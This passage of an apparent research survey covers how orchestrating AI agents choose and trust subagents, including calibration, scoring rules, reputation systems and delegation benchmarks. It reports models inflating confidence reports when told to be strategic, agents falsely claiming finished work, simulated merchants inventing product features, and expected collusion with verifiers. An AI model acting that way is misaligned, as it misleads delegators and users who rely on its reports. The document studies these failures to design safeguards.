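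The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and that it should maximise its payoff. The result is good evidence that a model will distort its reports when told to pursue fees, but weak evidence that an ordinary subagent would do so without such instructions. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could unintentionally produce such motives. The risk seems greater with an outside company's agent, whose owner earns money from each job, than with a subagent that the orchestrator's own developer runs.

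The distortion also appeared on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points in the game. The difference between its average confidence on right and wrong answers also fell by half, from 0.285 to 0.139, so its reports became less useful for separating tasks it would get right from tasks it would get wrong.

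### What the false reports cost

Arghal and colleagues measured the gains from delegation as how much better off a user is with a fully honest agent than with no agent. They calculated that a user who believed gpt-oss-120b's reports on the easy and hard tasks would lose 68% of those gains. A user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports could avoid only 29% of this loss, because the other 71% came from information the reports no longer contained.

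A simplified case with one round shows why discounting can't recover this information. Suppose every agent is strategic and 50 of 100 tasks are easy. If the agents report honestly, the user delegates the easy tasks and gains 0.25 on each, or 12.5 in total. At the model's measured reporting rates, agents give high reports on about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. She gains 12.3 on the easy tasks but loses 12.6 on the hard ones, at 0.45 each, so she ends up slightly worse off than with no agent.

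If she knows about the bluffing, she can work out that a high report now means a success rate just below 0.60, and she stops delegating. She avoids the small loss but still misses the 12.5 because she can't tell which of the 77 tasks are easy.

Believing strategic agents' reports does less harm when a larger share of agents are capable. But if every agent is strategic, a user who believes the reports is still better off with no agent unless more than 64% of agents are the type that finds most tasks easy.

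### Correcting the reports

A delegator can recalibrate a candidate's reports against checked results. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a correction to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after its attempts, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction kept the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates must have been close to the 35% average, so they give the delegator little help in deciding which subtasks to hand over.

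Changing the question can sometimes make the estimate more informative. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this could be due to chance, and GPT's discrimination did not improve. The average cost of a review by GPT, Gemini or Claude rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

When agents are strategic, recalibration can recover at most what the fully informed user recovers in the Confidence Game. It may recover less if agents learn how the delegator corrects their reports and inflate them further.

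The delegator also has to try some candidates that report a low chance of success, because otherwise it can't learn whether their estimates are too low.

### Paying for accuracy or results

A proper scoring rule gives the agent a reason to report accurately. In Hathidara's training, every attempt produced a result, and the agent gained nothing from being chosen. Neither is true when candidates compete for paid work. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research in economics and computer science showing that guarantees of truthful reporting can fail when the outcome depends on the decision, or when the forecaster has a stake in it.

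Suppose a delegator picks the candidate that reports the highest chance of success and pays it 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the reported chance and Y is 1 if the candidate succeeds and 0 if it fails. A candidate with a true chance of 0.7 faces a rival that reports 0.8. If it reports 0.7, it loses the job and earns nothing, but if it reports 0.85, it wins the job and earns about 0.77 on average. It therefore gains by exaggerating, even though the scoring rule is proper.

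The delegator could instead assign a small share of subtasks at random, whatever the candidates report, and pay for accurate reports only on those. A candidate's report would then have no effect on whether it was scored, so a truthful report would earn the highest score. But some subtasks would go to poor candidates, and the payments would have to outweigh what a candidate could earn by exaggerating to win the other subtasks.

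Payment by result doesn't require a stated probability. If a candidate earns w for a success and pays l for a failure, it gains from accepting only when its chance of success is above

l/(w + l).

With w = 2 and l = 3, the cutoff is 0.60, and the delegator can choose the amounts to match its own threshold. Barkan and colleagues' contracts worked this way, with a cutoff of 0.50. GPT-4.1's results show that the method fails when a candidate doesn't know its own ability. The method also requires an agent, or an owner, that responds to the payments.

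When a candidate accepts, the delegator learns only that the candidate believes it is above the cutoff, so it cannot tell a candidate at 0.65 from one at 0.95. The delegator also has to check the work before paying, because otherwise an agent could earn the reward just by claiming to have finished. Many of Smyth and colleagues' agents did this even without any payment.

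## Keeping a record of each agent's past work

A *reputation* is a summary of an agent's past performance that others use to decide whether to rely on it. A candidate can easily exaggerate its chance of completing the next subtask, but it has less control over what others recorded about its earlier subtasks.

Reputation matters most in open systems, where agents with different owners meet as strangers. A delegator usually can't test or inspect an outside agent beforehand, so the agent's record may be the only evidence available. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) makes a similar argument about online trade, where legal action against a stranger often costs more than the contract is worth. A survey by Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd adds that ratings give people a reason to behave well, because others check those ratings before dealing with them.

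A delegator can turn down an agent with a good record. Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for an agent's public history and "trust" for a private threshold that each delegator sets for each task. The same history may be good enough for formatting a table but not for moving money.

### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail turn a record of r successes and s failures into an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding next time:

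(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as starting each agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer's estimated success rate is 0.5. Adding the evidence produces a *beta distribution*, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is, and the formula gives the average of that distribution.

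| Record | Estimate | 90% range for the true rate | Chance the true rate is above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.97 | 51% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 89% |
| 90 in 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 to 0.94 | over 99% |

With the 0.70 threshold from the first worked example, the delegator should use the second and third agents but not the first, even though the first has never failed. The second and third have similar estimates, but ten more results could change the second agent's estimate a lot and would barely change the third's.

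A partly satisfactory job can add 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s instead of counting as a pass or fail. A valuable job can count as several, which makes it harder for an agent to build a high score from trivial work.

Agents also change over time, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old totals by a *forgetting factor* λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new result. Suppose an agent succeeds 50 times and then fails five times in a row. Its estimated success rate is still 0.89 without forgetting, but drops to 0.57 with λ = 0.9. But at that λ, the record never holds more than about ten tasks' worth of evidence, so even an agent that never fails can't rise above 0.92.

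### Reports from other agents

A single delegator rarely has a hundred results for each candidate, so it may also want to use other delegators' results. In the beta system, it can add their successes and failures to its own. This works only if the reports are independent and honest. For example, if two agents pass on a third agent's results, the total counts those results twice.

Jøsang and Ismail also let the delegator discount reports from sources it doesn't fully trust. Suppose a source has given good advice eight times out of eight and now reports 90 successes in 100. Because the source's own record is short, their formula limits the weight of its report, counting it as only about 6.5 successes and 0.7 failures. This gives an estimate of 0.81 instead of 0.89.

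*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) describes TRAVOS, a model for deciding when to ask other agents for reports and how much to trust each report. The delegator first calculates its confidence in its own estimate of an agent's success rate, meaning the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. With a distance of 0.1, the confidence is 27% after one success in one attempt, 67% after nine in ten, and over 99% after 90 in 100. If the confidence is below a set minimum, the delegator asks other agents for reports.

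TRAVOS judges a report by what happened after similar reports from the same source. Suppose the source rates a candidate at about 0.89, and the delegator sorts ratings into five equal ranges, so this one falls between 0.8 and 1. On 20 earlier occasions, the delegator used an agent that the source had rated in that range. If the agent succeeded on 18 of those occasions, TRAVOS estimates the probability that the new report is accurate at 0.82. If the agent succeeded on only 11, the probability is below 0.01. The lower the probability, the further TRAVOS moves the report towards the starting assumption that every success rate is equally likely.

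Other methods discount reports that differ from the majority, which fails if most sources are dishonest. TRAVOS doesn't need an honest majority, but its check on sources relies on the delegator's history with them, so a new delegator can't use it.

Even honest reports may not apply to the delegator that receives them. Teacy and colleagues note that an agent may put more effort into work for a client it values. The instructions given to AI agents also vary in quality, so an orchestrator that writes vague briefs will probably get worse results from a candidate than more careful orchestrators reported.

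EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, weights each agent's opinion by how much the rest of the network trusts that agent. Let c_ij be the share of its trust that agent i gives to agent j. The trust scores t satisfy

t_j = Σ_i c_ij · t_i

The algorithm starts with rough scores and recalculates them until they settle. A closed ring of agents could accumulate trust by rating one another highly, so at each step the algorithm returns part of the total trust to a few agents that the network's designers trust from the start.

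EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across the network, so they rank agents but don't show how likely any of them is to succeed. If every agent became equally less reliable, the scores might not change. A delegator could use the scores to decide whose reports to believe, but it would still need something like the beta formula to compare a candidate's chance of success with the 0.70 threshold.

### Records from a different kind of work

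Skill at one kind of task may be weak evidence of skill at another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of choosing an agent to audit the security of a financial contract that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but its only security experience is ten audits checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts reviewed the audits. A single score would favour the first agent, but there is much better evidence that the second can do this job.

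Chishti and colleagues propose giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each card gives more weight to results that are more recent or were checked more rigorously. A delegator choosing an agent for the audit would look only at each candidate's card for security work.

Separate cards each hold less evidence. The newer agent has 80 results but only 30 on its security card, so its estimated success rate on security work has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A delegator could reduce this problem by using the debugging record as a weak starting estimate, although Chishti and colleagues would ignore it entirely. They also rank kinds of checking from weak to strong without specifying how many scanner results equal one expert review, and they report no experiments.

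### Agents that game their records

Tomašev and colleagues point out that with a simple public ledger of results, an agent can raise its score by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest that other agents or institutions could also issue signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. They also suggest recording how the agent works, including whether it follows safety procedures and explains its reasoning clearly. Credentials make it harder to pass off easy work as evidence of a difficult skill if the issuer tests the skill properly.

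Agents can also help one another cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. Chishti and colleagues expect similar collusion between AI agents and the verifiers who check their work. They recommend assigning verifiers at random and having others repeat important checks.

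Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether reputation penalties can deter dishonest agents. Language models acted as merchants in a simulated marketplace and wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, they often invented features such as waterproofing, even with an instruction to be honest. The marketplace couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. After each round, it lowered a merchant's reputation by

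c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The marketplace forgives complaints up to the level τ, which was about 0.075, so honest merchants don't suffer for mistaken ones. Here λ controls how fast the penalty grows with reputation, and was about 3.6. The same complaints therefore cost a merchant with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so each complaint about one is likely to represent more dishonesty.

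With this penalty, honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 96% under the beta reputation system, which doesn't adjust for mistaken complaints. Buyers were also better off, partly because dishonest merchants lost customers.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a note after a fall in their score prompted them to reconsider their recent behaviour. When the lesson stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of invented features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The usual argument that reputation encourages good behaviour depends on agents connecting lost business with what they did, and these models mostly didn't do so unprompted. The experiment also concerns honesty in advertising rather than competence, and a penalty of this kind can't give an agent a skill it lacks.

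### New names and new versions

Jøsang and Ismail warn that an agent with a bad record can change its name and start again. Under their formula, an agent with two successes in ten has an estimate of 0.25, so a new name would double it to 0.5. Creating a new identity may take a software agent almost no effort.

A delegator can make this less attractive by starting newcomers well below 0.5, but this also penalises honest ones. Chishti and colleagues suggest other options, such as first giving newcomers demonstration tasks or harmless work, or requiring a deposit they lose if they perform badly. They leave finding the right balance to future experiments.

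Like a router's log, a record can also go out of date when an agent keeps its name but its model changes. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the beta model assumes a fixed chance of success. Forgetting old results helps when performance drifts, but a model update can change performance overnight. If the delegator knows about the update, it can immediately give the old record less weight. For example, counting 90 successes in 100 tasks as 9 in 10 lowers the estimate only from 0.89 to 0.83 but lets new results change it much faster. If the owner updates the model without telling anyone, the delegator has to detect the change from the results.

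### Why a delegator has to explore

A delegator learns only about the agents it uses. Suppose it tries A and B once each. A fails and B succeeds, so it estimates their success rates at 0.33 and 0.67. If the true rates are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, a delegator that always picks the agent with the higher estimate will probably never use A again. Its estimate for B will settle near 0.6, and its estimate for A will stay at 0.33. If a correct result is worth 10 and both agents cost the same, using B instead of A loses an average of 3 per task.

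Trying an uncertain agent often loses little by comparison. In the running example, the orchestrator earns 6 on average by doing a subtask itself, and delegating earns 10p − 1. A candidate with one success in one attempt has p = 0.67, so trying it again earns an expected 0.33 less than doing the work alone. But the candidate has a two-thirds chance of succeeding, which would raise its estimate to 0.75 and make delegating worth 0.5 more than doing the work alone. The trial therefore gains an average of 0.33 on each later subtask of the same kind, and is worthwhile if more than one such subtask follows. This calculation applies to subtasks whose failures do no further damage.

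Upper confidence bound, or UCB, is a standard rule for deciding when to explore. At round t, it chooses the agent with the highest

success rate so far + c · √(log t / n)

where n is how many times the delegator has used that agent and c sets how strongly it explores. The second term is a bonus for agents with little evidence. Suppose that by round 20, with c = 1, agent A has succeeded in two of four attempts and agent B in ten of 16. A scores 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37 and B scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06, so the delegator tries A again. A's bonus shrinks each time, and the delegator returns to B unless A starts doing better.

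In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models explore in this way. A model had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, it saw how often it had used each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Choi and colleagues ran this 50-round test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

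All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one. UCB tried both peers and then mostly used the better one.

Choosing the worse peer isn't a serious mistake in this test, because 50 rounds are too few to distinguish 60% from 50% reliably. Even a model that always chose the worse peer would get only five fewer answers right on average. But the same pattern appeared when the gaps between peers were larger. Qwen often gave nearly all the questions to a peer that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50%. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer too soon.

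Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen help choosing between two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. They counted a run as locked onto the worse peer if the model chose that peer in most of the last ten rounds. They measured regret against always choosing the better peer.

| How the choice was made | Runs locked onto the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the ordinary prompt | 50% | 20.0 |
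| Model with the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Model with UCB scores already calculated | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB alone | 0% | 9.8 |

The model could follow the scores but often failed to calculate them. An orchestrator's developer can avoid this by having ordinary code keep the record and calculate the scores.

For more complicated settings, Choi and colleagues propose MACE, which lets the bonus depend on the situation. It describes each candidate peer with nine numbers, including the peer's past performance and how much its current answer differs from the agent's own. MACE uses these numbers to predict how much consulting each peer would help, and adds a larger bonus when the agent has little experience with that peer in similar situations.

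In one test, ten Qwen agents each held one text passage, and answering the question required two of the ten passages. Agents prompted to choose whom to consult had higher regret than agents that chose at random. Agents using MACE had lower regret than both groups, and kept this advantage after learning stopped. In another test, on difficult science questions, a prompted GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions, even though two other peers were available.

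Choi and colleagues also prove that, if a linear model can describe the peers' usefulness, MACE's expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T · log T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They construct a case where always choosing the peer with the best record so far gives regret that grows in proportion to T, so the average never shrinks to zero. The proof covers only that simple rule, but the models' early commitments resemble it.

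MACE is less suited to ordinary delegation than UCB because it requires every peer to have already attempted the task. It compares the peers' current answers before deciding which one to read in full, but a delegator choosing who should do a subtask has no answers to compare. The delegator could still include a description of the subtask among the numbers, so that it explores an agent separately on debugging and on security audits.

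Another way to explore is to add some randomness. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that scores each agent on its reputation, its workload and how well its skills match the task. The system then picks an agent at random, giving higher-scoring agents better odds, so a low-scoring agent still gets occasional work. Across five trials of 150 rounds, it completed 93.3% of tasks, more than versions with some of its parts removed.

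### A simulated labour market

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) show in *Diagon* what can go wrong with the records themselves. They built a market where 25 agents hired one another. The agents ran on five different models and specialised in five skills, such as data science and web work. Each agent received tasks that it had to pass on, and could also bid for other agents' tasks. Bidders submitted a price and a plan, and the hiring agent weighed these along with each bidder's reputation.

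After seeing the finished work, the hiring agent decided how much of the bid to pay, from half to the full amount. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Liu and colleagues ran this market ten times for 24 rounds each.

When agents traded tasks, the value of the work minus its computing cost was 1.58 times as high per completed task as when they did their own. But payment was a poor measure of quality. Hiring agents recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for tasks that scored above 0 and below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. This is partly because correlations tend to be lower within a narrow range of quality. Even so, 14% of the work that scored at least 0.5 received less than 95% of the agreed price.

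These errors affect reputation because a contractor's reputation in Diagon is the average share of its bids that clients paid, which is a record of payment rather than competence. A contractor with a score of 0.9 may do good work, or it may have found generous clients. Clients also keep whatever they don't pay, so they have a reason to underpay for good work. A delegator that used these scores to estimate competence would bring these distortions into its decisions.

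Human ratings have similar problems. Yu and Singh's *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research showing that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings were closely correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated. Agents in Diagon also formed many more two-way trading relationships than chance would produce, so a payment may partly reflect the relationship. To keep a record of competence, a market would need to store the result of a separate quality check with each payment.

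Liu and colleagues also tried showing each agent which model family its trading partners belonged to. Trade between families fell sharply, the largest effect of any rule change they tested. Neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. This makes the exploration problem worse, because agents that trade mostly within their own family collect little evidence about the others.

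### How models respond to a teammate's record

A record also affects how closely a delegator checks an agent's work after choosing it. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this in a game where four agents each know one part of the password they need to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check another part, or submit a complete password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, and if nobody submits one in a round, a random agent dies. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen controlled whether the fourth gave right answers.

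Chen compared how often each model paid for checks when it remembered earlier games and when it didn't. The difference shows how much the model relies on its teammates' records. When the fourth agent was always right, four of the six models made far fewer checks:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
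| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Failures reversed some of this trust. When the fourth agent was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the agent responsible, compared with 7% without memory. Opus and Sonnet instead spread their extra checks across the whole team, including agents that had never failed.

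Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the spacing of failures mattered more than their number. When the fourth agent failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that agent. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. The beta system would score these records almost identically after 11 games with a forgetting factor of 0.9, giving 0.80 for the early pair of failures and 0.79 for the spread-out pair. Chen suggests that the models remember a simplified story in which two failures in a row, but not two separate ones, make an agent "unreliable".

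The exact figures are uncertain because Chen ran each condition with failures only ten times per model, and the condition without failures only five times. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, so models may behave differently when checking takes skill.

Constant checking was also risky in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every condition. In the games with failures, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password, and the other 1% because it had submitted a wrong one. The game penalizes delay severely, but an orchestrator with a deadline faces a milder version of the same trade-off when it decides how much of a proven subagent's work to recheck.

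## Letting the orchestrating model judge its peers

An orchestrator can also pick a model itself by considering the subtask and the models it could call, without using a router, a round of bids or a formal record.

The orchestrator wrote the subtask, so its context includes what the result is for and what has already gone wrong. It can read a description of a newly released model that has no logged results, and the orchestrator's developer doesn't need to build or maintain a separate router.

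The orchestrator can also revise its decision while a subagent is working. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a subagent that runs into trouble pause, ask for a different goal, more tools or a larger budget, and then continue from where it stopped. Without these requests, the orchestrator can step in only when the subagent finishes. If a subagent has to run for at least 40 steps to work coherently, a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and the orchestrator must respond within ten steps, it will be in time for at most 10/40 = 25% of problems. On three sets of long tasks, allowing these requests raised task success by an average of 9.1% over the best alternative.

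All this helps the orchestrator choose a subagent only if it can judge its peers. Some developers rely on a prompt for this, and others train the orchestrator on the results of its delegations.

### Prompted orchestrators

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, tested prompted models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Each model first worked with basic tools such as web search, and then with other models to call as well. The costs are averages per question over this exam and a second set of questions:

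| Orchestrator | Tools only | Cost | Tools and other models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 30.2¢ | 21.2% | 17.8¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8% | 76.2¢ | 34.6% | 52.5¢ |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7% | 1.3¢ | 30.6% | 27.6¢ |

GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate, because it sent most of its calls to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family. Claude and Qwen mostly called GPT-5. Calling GPT-5 was a good default when it was the strongest model available, but it required little judgement and made Qwen about 20 times as expensive as when Qwen worked alone.

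### Orchestrators trained on results

In reinforcement learning, the orchestrator attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way. A failed attempt scored zero, and a successful one scored more if it was cheap, fast and in line with the user's preferences. They varied which models were available and their prices, so that the orchestrator had to use the prices and descriptions it was given. Another language model had written each model's description from that model's attempts at ten sample tasks.

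After training, the small model scored 37.1% on the exam at 9.2 cents per question, a third of what it had cost before with the same tools and models. With a set of models not used in its training, it scored 22.0%, compared with 17.8% for the best untrained orchestrator.

A long run contains many choices but only one final result, so it is hard to tell which choices helped. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning to the same point in a run, trying different choices and comparing the results. It scores each choice by the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary choice that failed every time. Like the beta reputation system, it calculates this probability with the beta distribution. A choice that led to success in one of two runs scores 0.80, and one that succeeded in four of eight scores 0.99, because the larger sample is stronger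 evidence.

The estimate exists only in the training procedure. The orchestrator is given anonymous names such as "model_a", with rankings of ability and cost, and assigns work without stating a probability. During training, it learned to send the cheaper model a larger share of calls on mathematics problems (up from 59% to 75%) and a smaller share on simulated household tasks (down from 55% to 32%).

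This is less impressive than it sounds, because both names referred to the same Qwen model, and the "stronger" one just had twice the context window. Learning which tasks need more context is probably easier than learning how different models compare. A better test added a larger model with no further training, and the orchestrator's scores rose on all seven benchmarks. MasRouter, a trained router, lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points on average when Liu and colleagues changed its models or their descriptions. The rankings in these tests were accurate, however, and wrong ones could mislead an orchestrator that depends on them.

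An orchestrator that never states an estimate of its peers' competence may still choose well, and testers can compare its choices with those of an optimal policy. But nobody can check its calibration, and a developer can't raise the threshold for delegating when a failure would do more damage. Instead, the developer has to change the prompt or train the orchestrator further so that it learns the new trade-off.

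Ruan and colleagues trained an orchestrator to imitate expert delegations, and also improved its prompt over repeated runs without changing the model. Feng and colleagues use subagents' requests as feedback. If a subagent had to ask for a missing tool, training treats the original assignment as faulty, unless the request arose because the user changed the task halfway through. This method raised the success of small orchestrators by an average of 10.0% over other training methods.

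### Five levels of information about peers

*DecisionBench*, published in May 2026, tests how prompted models delegate with different amounts of information about their peers. It uses 11 models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the much cheaper MiniMax M2.5. Each model took a turn as orchestrator, with the other ten as peers.

The 425 tasks come from three suites. GAIA contains general questions that require tools, τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. Running every task with 11 orchestrators under five conditions gives 23,375 task instances.

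To delegate, the orchestrator names a peer and writes a subtask, and the peer sees only that part of the job. The profiles come from a separate set of tasks that every model attempted beforehand. A program labelled the steps of those attempts with seven skills, such as information retrieval and numerical computation, and calculated each model's pass rate for each skill.

In the first condition, the orchestrator had only its peers' names. In the second, it could also look up a profile of any peer, with measured pass rates and costs. In the other three, it could still look up profiles, and its prompt also contained a short description of every peer, drawn from published claims, measured pass rates or the opinions of two other language models.

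The main measure of how well the model chooses a peer is *fidelity@1*, the share of delegations that go to the peer with the best record on the skill needed. More generally, fidelity@k is the share that go to any of the k peers with the best records. Choosing among ten peers at random would give a fidelity@1 of about 10%.

| What the orchestrator had | Fidelity@1 | Delegations scored | Delegations per GAIA task | GAIA score |
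|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 | 0.41 | 40.7% |
| Profiles to look up | 29.5% | 122 | 0.19 | 40.8% |
| Profiles, plus published claims in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 | 0.28 | 39.5% |
| Profiles, plus pass rates in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 | 0.31 | 40.3% |
| Profiles, plus model opinions in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 | 0.29 | 39.3% |

Given only their peers' names, the models did only slightly better than chance. Fidelity doubled when they could look up the peers' profiles, but it was lower than that when the prompt also described the peers. *DecisionBench* suggests that listing peers in the prompt encourages models to react to familiar names instead of reading the profiles.

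That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The fairest comparison is between the two conditions that used measured pass rates, where fidelity was 29.5% without the descriptions in the prompt and 20.8% with them. With so few delegations, that gap could be due to chance. The names-only condition was also the only one whose prompt lacked advice about when delegating is worthwhile, so some of the improvement from 14.2% to 29.5% may come from that advice.

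### Why better choices did not raise quality

Average quality hardly changed on any of the three suites. The largest difference from the names-only condition was a drop of 2.3 percentage points on τ-bench, and no condition had a statistically reliable effect across all the runs.

One reason is that the models rarely delegated: only 89 times in 7,260 runs on τ-bench, and 0.19 times per task on GAIA among models that could look up profiles. Even if choosing the best peer over another raised the chance of solving the whole task by 20 percentage points, which is generous, the roughly 15-point rise in fidelity would raise the average score by only 0.19 × 0.15 × 20 ≈ 0.6 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

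The higher fidelity also came from making fewer poor delegations. Among the delegations scored, those to the best peer fell from 48 to 36, while those to other peers fell from 291 to 86. This may explain why the average cost fell slightly on all three suites while quality stayed the same.

The profiles were noisy too. Claude Opus 4.7's profile gives an 82% pass rate for following company policy, but this is based on nine successes in 11 attempts, which is compatible with true rates from about 52% to 95%. The two language models that wrote opinions often disagreed about a peer's strengths, and their rankings of its skills had an average correlation of 0.54.

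Noise in the profiles affects fidelity, because the peer with the best record may not be the best peer. An orchestrator can lose credit for choosing another peer that is equally good. Fidelity also doesn't include price, so an orchestrator can score lower for correctly picking a much cheaper peer with a slightly lower chance of success.

The averages hide large differences between models. When Gemini 3 Flash could look up profiles, its GAIA score rose from 40.6% to 57.1% and its fidelity from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 4.5 points in the same condition. Each model ran only once per condition, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

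### A preference for the same vendor

Some models favoured peers from their own company. GPT-5.5 had one other OpenAI model among its ten peers, so random choices would have sent that model 10% of delegations. GPT-5.5 sent it 36.5%. This figure is based on only 52 delegations, enough to show a preference but too few to measure it precisely.

The preference was weaker or absent in the other models. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose its own company's other model 1.53 times as often as chance, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.48 times as often. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the other Google model less often than chance.

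A model that favours peers from its own family can be making a mistake, as GPT-5's poor results with GPT-5-mini show, though a related model may be the best peer for the job. Favouring relatives may also keep a model from learning about other peers, as with the models that kept choosing the same peer in the exploration tests.

### How much perfect delegation could add

*DecisionBench* also estimates how well the models could have done with ideal delegation. For each task, it identifies the main skill and assumes that the orchestrator gives the whole task to the peer with the best record on that skill, and that this peer succeeds at the rate in its profile.

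| Suite | Measured quality | Estimated ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 26.9 |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15.3 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31.3 |

This estimate is optimistic, partly because the peer with the best record has often been lucky. Suppose ten peers all have a true success rate of 75%, and each attempts 11 tasks. The best record among them will average about 93%, so a ceiling that treats this record as the peer's true ability would be about 18 points too high. The best records in *DecisionBench* may be based on more than 11 attempts, which would reduce the effect.

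The estimate also assumes that the peer has all the information it needs, but the peer sees only what the orchestrator writes. It leaves out the work of briefing the peer and using its answer. If peers achieved only 70% of their recorded success rates, the gaps would shrink to between 6 and 19 points. The estimate is too low in one respect, because an orchestrator could split a task among several specialists instead of giving it all to one peer.

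Much of the gap comes from using weak orchestrators. MiniMax M2.5 solved 17% of the GAIA tasks and would have reached 80% by delegating every task to the best peer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93%, so it had almost nothing to gain. A user could get much of the improvement by giving the whole job to a stronger model from the start.

### Deciding whether to delegate

Choosing the right peer matters only if the subtask should be delegated at all. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested this decision on 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation, and wrote an ideal delegation plan for each. The plan used subagents in 89 tasks, and in the other 77 the main agent could work efficiently alone.

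The table shows six of the eight models tested. "Missed" is the share of the 89 tasks in which the model failed to delegate, and "needless" is the share of the 77 in which it delegated anyway. The last column covers the tasks where the model chose to delegate, and compares its success rate on them with its rate when working alone.

| Model | Missed | Needless | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
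| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +19% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +29% |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | −25% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything and succeeded less often as a result. Kimi K3 delegated cautiously and gained the most. MiniMax M3 delegated even less and did worse when it delegated, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference.

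Ding and colleagues then gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plans. Its delegations matched them closely, scoring 92.5% on a measure that penalizes both missed and unnecessary subagents, up from 27.1% without the plans. It succeeded on the tasks it delegated about as often as when it worked alone. On those it solved, it needed 13% fewer sequential steps but cost more than three times as much.

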